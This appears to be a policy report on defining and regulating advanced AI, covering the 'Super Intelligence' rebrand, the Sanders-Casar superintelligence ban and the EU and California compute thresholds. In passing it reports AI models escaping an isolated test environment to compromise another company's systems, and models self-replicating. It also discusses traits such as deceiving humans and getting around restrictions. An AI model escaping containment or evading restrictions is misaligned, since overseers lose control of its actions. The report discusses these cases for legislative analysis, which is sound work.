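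The administration's stated reason is that the old name no longer fits the technology. According to the order, frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly represent a new era. Trump made the same argument in December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super," as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

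The order justifies the new name by pointing to frontier systems, but defines Super Intelligence as everything the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which includes spam filters and software that suggests what to watch next.

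Bello (2026), in the Tech Policy Press article *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that "the word got bigger and the meaning, for now, did not." Superintelligence already referred to a level of capability that current systems have not reached. Yoshua Bengio, for example, describes it as AI that is "smarter than humans across the board". Bello argues that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems would need closer checks.

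This is right about the word, although the order hasn't removed any existing check. A legislature can still define "superintelligence" its own way in a statute, as the sponsors of bills to prohibit it have done. But the order does harm ordinary debate, because the executive branch's term now covers both spam filters and the superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban in December. Representative Ted Lieu has said that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". That would preserve the distinction in Congress but leave two branches of government using the same term with different meanings.

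Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. The proposal was due on 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition. If a new statute reserved Super Intelligence for the most capable models, it would restore the distinction that Bello wants to keep. Simply replacing one term with the other would write the same ambiguity into statutes on research funding and technical standards.

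Agencies have mostly complied, at different speeds. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change, found that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". A White House fact sheet also applies the new term retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies". Searches of federal records for government action on superintelligence will therefore return a lot of material about ordinary software.

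The Pentagon has renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026), but section 1535 still reserves a seat for the "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In *AI by any other name*, an analysis for privacy and AI lawyers, Dickey expects that the practical difficulty for organisations will be managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all.

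*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day Trump signed the order. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explains that a new task force is to carry out the accord with six frontier developers, and that the task force's leader may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

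### The new name abroad

The United States has also been pressing other governments to adopt the term. On 17 October the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund issued a chair's statement that refers to "advanced intelligence technologies" and does not mention artificial intelligence. Bello connects this wording to the American campaign. It looks like a compromise, since it avoids the old name without accepting the new one, but it has no established technical or legal meaning. That is tolerable in a statement about the world economy, but an agreement to inspect or restrict certain models would need a more precise term.

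Some governments are already asking for such an agreement. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States could convene without using the word "superintelligence", provided they agree on the thresholds and who will measure them.

Measuring AI capabilities may prove harder than agreeing on terms. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Both teams could examine the models, but Bello points out that companies often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, so a model could cross an agreed threshold without any government knowing it exists.

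## Proposed laws that would ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make developing or deploying superintelligent AI in the United States a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released the full text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Congress could leave AGI undefined in section 1535 because no company's duties depended on the term, but a law that sends people to prison needs a precise definition of what it bans.

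In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement on superintelligence whose backers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A public statement can leave the exact boundary of the prohibition undefined because it isn't legally binding.

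Sanders and Casar point to recent failures of control as the reason to act now. In the best-known case, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment in July, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

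### What the bill covers

Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on the day of the announcement. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so. The second is that it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

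The wording seems to have become stricter over the next three weeks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the released text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also refers to AI that "exceeds" human cognition. On these accounts, a system that only equals people is no longer a superintelligence. The other part of the definition now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

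The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it identifies by training compute of 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, Stan reports, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department, which would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

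Companies that break the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety team, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about the same risks, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured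 approach is necessary".

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

If the act had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a federal prosecutor charging the company with deploying a superintelligence would have had to prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

The first question is which people the system should be compared with. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world. The prosecutor would choose the typical adult and the defence would choose the best in the world, but the summary supports neither reading. Test scores alone wouldn't settle it. Almost nobody could match Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but its 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show whether it matches people unless people have been tested on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, and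 Astra beat it on 96% of levels when run with the more favourable software, which would be good evidence, but only about one kind of puzzle.

"A broad range" is even harder to apply. With a pass mark of 80%, GPT-5 would have passed in three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, and reasonable people could disagree about whether three is broad. The words "or tasks" help the prosecutor, who could skip the domains and list tasks such as translating a contract, finding a bug or summarising a medical history, but the defence could list just as many failures. "Most", the word Stan reports from the released text, looks more exact than "a broad range", but nobody can say whether a system outperforms humans at most tasks without a complete list of tasks to count. No such list exists, and whoever wrote one would in effect decide the case.

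The phrase "can easily be modified" would stop a developer from switching off one ability, selling the model as legal and leaving customers to switch the ability back on. But the summary doesn't specify who must find the modification easy. Someone with a copy of the model can retrain it, while a customer who only has a chat window can't. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the software around the model, without any retraining, and a jury would probably call that easy. It is less clear whether expensive retraining would count as easy, since a sum that a university department couldn't afford might be trivial compared with the cost of building the model. A legal model could also become illegal if someone other than its developer later invented a technique that made the modification easy.

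Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. Many models can write a plan for taking over a country, but the definition also requires the ability to carry it out. Evidence of that ability would have to come from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion or resistance to shutdown, and expert witnesses would argue about whether the results together prove it. The summary's reference to "undermining" the government sets a standard that is easier to prove, perhaps too easy. A model that is good at breaking into federal computers or flooding an election with false stories might undermine a government while being far from able to disempower humanity.

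The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. A company that tests its models thoroughly is more likely to know about the risk, and its test reports could be used as evidence against it, while a careless competitor could claim it didn't know. Compulsory testing would remove that advantage, which is one argument for having a regulator in addition to criminal prosecution.

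These vague terms are also a practical problem for the sponsors, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. OpenAI would challenge a ban on those grounds.

### When a ban on superintelligence describes AGI

The September 3 wording is closer to most definitions of AGI than to superintelligence. Senator Rounds's 2025 bill used nearly the same language to define AGI for a Pentagon committee to study, whereas the Sanders-Casar summary uses it to describe a system that the government would have to destroy. Axios noted that the announcement came on the same day as Brockman's remarks about Astra and AGI. If Brockman was right about Astra, it would have met the proposal's definition of a banned superintelligence when it was released.

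The act could treat Wren, the invented office model, inconsistently. Wren matches a typical professional in most office occupations, so a prosecutor could plausibly call it a superintelligence under the summary, which would expose the company to dissolution, the act's harshest measure. But Wren took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so it isn't "advanced AI", and the temporary pause, the act's mildest measure, would not stop the company's work on it. Requiring a system to *exceed* people removes this particular problem, since Wren only equals them.

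*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) builds on that argument and proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which keeps it distinct from AGI. A criminal statute that used this test would be far too lenient on developers, because it would permit a system that could run a war as long as humans were still better at some other cognitive task, such as judging a poem.

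Supporters of a broad ban can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that its purpose is to stop a system before it becomes dangerous. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so a ban that tried to start at that point would probably start too late. Starting at human level leaves a margin for error. The margin also matters for models that a company uses internally before release, which the bill covers, according to Reason. On this view, some harmless systems will fall under the ban, and the new department can sort them out.

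The last step is the weak point because a department can refine its own rules on testing and approval, but the definition of a crime is in the statute. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to give the department express power to refine that definition, and many legislators would hesitate to vote for a permanent ban whose scope depends on an official's decision.

### How "and" and "or" change the result

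Sanders and Casar join the two parts of their definition with "or". If they had used "and", a system would have to both beat people in most domains and be able to disempower humanity before the ban applied. Reason reports that the released bill also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The table applies each version to five imaginary systems.

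| Imaginary system | Beats people in most domains | Could disempower humanity | Ban with "and" | Ban with "or" | Ban with "or" plus precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Coding model that greatly speeds up AI research but is mediocre at other work | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Office model that outdoes people at most mental work but can't act without approval | Yes | No | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
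| Biology model that could create and release a catastrophic virus but can do little else | No | Yes | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| System with all of these abilities | Yes | Yes | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A ban worded with "and" would not cover the virus-designing model, which is hard to defend if the concern is human survival. Wording it with "or" would cover that model, but also an office model that may be no danger to anyone, though it may well put people out of work.

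Testing errors make it more important whether a law bans models that show any one listed trait or only those that show all of them. Suppose officials test for six traits, each test wrongly flags an ordinary model one time in twenty, and the errors are independent. If one flag is enough for a ban, about 26% of ordinary models will be banned. If a model must show all six traits, and each test detects a real one nine times in ten, false alarms practically disappear, but 47% of the systems that have all six will escape the ban. Better tests reduce both numbers, but a drafter who can't get them has to choose which mistake is worse, much as Weitzel suggests.

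The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, relies less on the term "superintelligence". It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy advanced systems until the systems met the programme's criteria, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The tests would include attempts to break a model's safeguards and assessments by third parties. The programme would also have to assess superintelligence and draw up options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation.

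The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, which the Sanders-Casar summary doesn't mention. The definition would exclude a brilliant system that only answers one question at a time if "and" joins this requirement to the rest, but would cover any agent that someone can leave running overnight, including Astra, if the word is "or". The choice matters less in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because companies would have to submit advanced AI for testing whether or not it is superintelligent. If the definition were too broad, officials would study some systems unnecessarily, but nobody would face prison as a result.

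### Banning the precursors instead

A ban might avoid the argument about superintelligence by prohibiting what comes before it. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a lawyer's essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a law identifies the forbidden system by the catastrophe it causes, the law can't apply until the catastrophe has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. The essay recommends defining the capabilities and risk factors that lead to such a catastrophe, which officials can test for in advance.

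The six traits in the Sanders-Casar bill are an attempt to do this. They include the abilities to speed up AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits. Most are much easier to test than a general comparison with humanity.

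Current models also have these traits. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. The objection is strong and could be broader. Any chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans, and "possess" might cover a student who has downloaded a model to a laptop.

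Supporters could answer that this can't be what the bill means. If every leading model were already permanently banned, there would be little left for the temporary pause to cover or for the new department to charter, and courts try to avoid readings that make large parts of a law pointless. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the "medical breakthroughs" it could bring. But a judge has to start with the words of the statute, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would want more certainty than an argument about the bill's structure can provide. Setting a level for each trait would be safer, such as how much a model must improve a novice's chances of making a weapon compared with using a search engine.

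The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the definition still depends on the disputed term. The bill's list of six traits limits this problem as long as courts treat the list as complete. If they treated the traits as examples, almost any improvement in AI might qualify as a precursor, since better memory or faster chips could also lead to superintelligence.

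Casar has since suggested a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" in November, and he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* shows that another member of Congress was also pressing the issue after Democrats did well in the midterm elections.

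A skinny bill would still need a definition. Reason found that the existing bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, and it isn't clear how much AI must speed up AI research to have "greatly" accelerated it. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop ordinary work. Congress might do better to prohibit an activity, such as letting an AI system train its successor without a person approving each major step. Investigators could check a company's records for violations without having to decide how intelligent the system was.

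In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. This method does not require the law to describe a dangerous model, and inspectors can find a building site more easily than they can detect a model's capabilities. However, the ban would apply to AI data centres regardless of their use, so it would delay software that reads hospital scans as well as superintelligence.

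## Training compute as a legal threshold in Europe and California

The European Union and California base their rules for the most capable models on training compute, which inspectors can easily measure by counting processors and hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both thresholds are proxies for capability, and they are becoming less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

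### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer carries out about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

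training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model whose low reported cost some observers doubted, is a useful example. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3's training compute is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only a small share are active for any one token. Using the total in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put V3 far above the European threshold.

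The other method uses chip time. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second to match the first estimate. Chips of that type can do roughly 10¹⁵ at standard precision, and a third of the maximum is plausible. The two estimates therefore agree, although DeepSeek supplied the figures for both. V3's reported cost was about $5.5 million. At the same cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million and one of 10²⁶ about $170 million.

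California counts all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips can do several times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold sooner for the same money.

Lawmakers have good reasons to accept such details. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating powerful models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists three advantages of compute over other measures. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting it, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check it. A capability test, by contrast, can't be run until the model exists. Compute also has some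 connection to what a model can do, and the research group Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy" for capabilities.

In practice, developers calculate their own training compute and decide whether the law applies to them, and outside checks are mostly theoretical so far. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI rule in New York also let companies decide whether they were covered, and many concluded that they weren't.

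### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

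A developer can contest the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The maker of a huge video generator might show, for instance, that the model can't write code or answer questions about chemistry. The developer has to make the case, and the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must bring new reasons.

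The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria it may use, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the energy and money spent on training, and results on capability tests. The Commission may also consider a model's reach, which 10,000 registered business users are enough to establish. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model overlooked using the numerical criteria. Wren, the invented office model, was trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption, but the Commission could designate it because of its abilities or, by the third year, its 60 million users.

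The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but it doesn't specify whether the number should go up or down.

A wider tier below the systemic-risk one covers all general-purpose models, whose developers have documentation and transparency duties. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier, so the Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the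 consultation draft had suggested 10²².

Even the higher figure is low. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the guidelines cite eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained using 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Models of that size can run on a laptop. The threshold is only a guide, since the Act also requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of tasks, so a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify however much compute was used to train it.

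The guidelines also use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. This exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for their customers, but it also exempts someone who retrains a model to ignore its safety rules, because that takes far less than a third.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* is not binding, but it says it will guide enforcement. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

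### California's two tests

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology, this total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold during the second stage.

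A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The National Law Review explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but that the most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to the large ones. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

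The revenue test spares a company that can raise the money for one big training run but has few lawyers and compliance staff. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Revenue is an odd measure for this industry because investors will put billions into a company that has yet to sell anything, and such a company could train the most capable model in the world without counting as "large".

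The same analysis shows that legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the law's scope. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the three definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets these criteria well. The department must also make sure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development, and compute has begun to identify those models poorly. The statute sets no priority among these considerations.

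Other American rules have used similar thresholds. President Joe Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The bill that Newsom vetoed used a training cost of $100 million. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, puts duties only on developers, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

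### How efficiency moves models under the threshold

Developers keep finding better training methods, data and model designs, so a model needs less compute each year to reach the same capability. This weakens the assumption behind compute thresholds that a given amount of compute produces a given level of capability.

The trend is hard to measure because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and models released far apart have often not been tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical model that puts the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. Two models with no benchmarks in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Using this scale, the paper estimates that the compute required for a given level of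 capability fell by a factor of about six a year.

Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. After *t* years at that rate it takes 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.

| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | California's 10²⁶ | The EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | At the threshold | Above |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | Below | Below |

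After about 15 months, reproducing the ability takes less compute than the EU's threshold. After two years, a company could do it for less than $5 million at V3's cost per operation. Before the end of the fourth year, it would take fewer than 10²³ operations, the minimum the Commission uses to classify a model as general-purpose.

The factor of six is an estimate and could easily be too high for this purpose. Developers have strong reasons to raise benchmark scores, and an efficient way to improve a mathematics score may do little for a model's ability to design a pathogen. If the true figure were three a year, matching today's 10²⁶ model would still take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, just over the European threshold. A slower rate would only delay the problem by about a year.

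However, companies keep buying more processors, so each year more of them train models above any fixed threshold. Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

Because both trends are real, a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are well behind the leaders and misses more and more that can do what the leaders could do when the law passed. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems. If a law is meant for the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should follow the compute used to train the leading models, which has usually risen. If it is meant for a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves. If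 efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months, so an annual review would always be late.

### Leading models below 10²⁶

Until December 2026, most people assumed that the leading American models were well above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders had to estimate it, and their estimates were typically too high. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier.

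Counting the training that follows pretraining, as SB 53 does, would not close the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure already includes this later training.

Most of the Claude models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law, even though some were at the frontier. SB 53 therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one of these models, or to report critical safety incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the public has probably lost little, but the company could legally shorten those reports.

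Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough. One commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a company that trained each of its models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53, even if it earned $10 billion a year and matched Anthropic's best models. The revenue test wouldn't cover it, because that test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

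The EU's lower threshold does better, since any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations falls under its presumption of systemic risk. But Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, so it is unclear how many are in that range and how many are below it.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

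That is a point in Anthropic's favour, though others see the proposal as self-interested. In October David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that uses the 10²⁵ threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs of leading models, and that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones.

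Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken the first half of this. The largest models may well use 10²⁷, but some that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that. The second half is stronger, because a well-funded start-up can afford a run that costs around $17 million, and such runs will get cheaper. Whether that matters depends on what the bill would require of the start-up and whether it exempts small companies, as California does from its heavier duties.

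The outcome in Washington could also settle the matter in California, because SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. The department stopped taking public comments on the definitions on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Under mandatory standards, a model that falls outside the definition might avoid a safety test, rather than just some paperwork as it does today.

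### Compute spent on other models and at use

Compute thresholds date from a time when nearly all of a model's ability came from one long training run on text. Developers now put more effort into the stages before and after that run, and the law covers some of those stages better than others.

Both laws count reinforcement learning, but distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. The larger model's developer may have used 10²⁶ operations or more to train it, and the small model gains some of the benefit with a fraction of the compute. Under the AI Act's preamble, training compute includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model produces for another to learn from. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to write 10 trillion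 tokens. That is twice the EU's threshold before the small model's own training has started. California's definition mentions the original run and later modifications but not synthetic data. A company that buys the text from someone else may not know how much compute went into it.

Neither threshold covers the compute that customers use when they run the model. Many models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. Software around the model can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's games. Bommasani and colleagues cite this shift from training to use as one reason compute thresholds are becoming less reliable. Including this compute in the total would not help much. Nobody knows the figure before release, so the law would lose the main advantage of counting compute, and a popular model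 that answers simple questions would soon be rated more dangerous than a more capable one with few users.

Compute still matters. The LessWrong commenter points out that if a model like Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶. He guesses that Anthropic's next large model will use around 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The largest training runs will keep crossing the thresholds for some time, and the models most likely to fall below them are smaller ones that come a little later and perform nearly as well.

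### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. If legislators use it at all, it may work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Regulators would then use capability tests and evidence of how people use the model to decide which duties apply.

A filter of this kind should be set low, because including a harmless model only creates some paperwork for the developer and the regulator, while missing a dangerous one means that nobody examines it more closely. California's threshold is too high by this standard, since most of a leading company's models now fall below it and there is no second stage in which officials could add one of them. The European system is much closer to what the report recommends, because a developer can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can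 add a model that falls below the threshold. This depends on the Commission having staff who can judge the arguments. A model above 10²⁵ is subject to the full set of European duties unless the developer wins its case, so for most developers the threshold also determines whether those duties apply.

For the closer look, the report describes four kinds of threshold and finds a precedent for each outside AI.

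| What the threshold measures | Possible AI version | Precedent | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping US injury records | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training | Weak guide to risk |
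| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's extra rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know who uses them |

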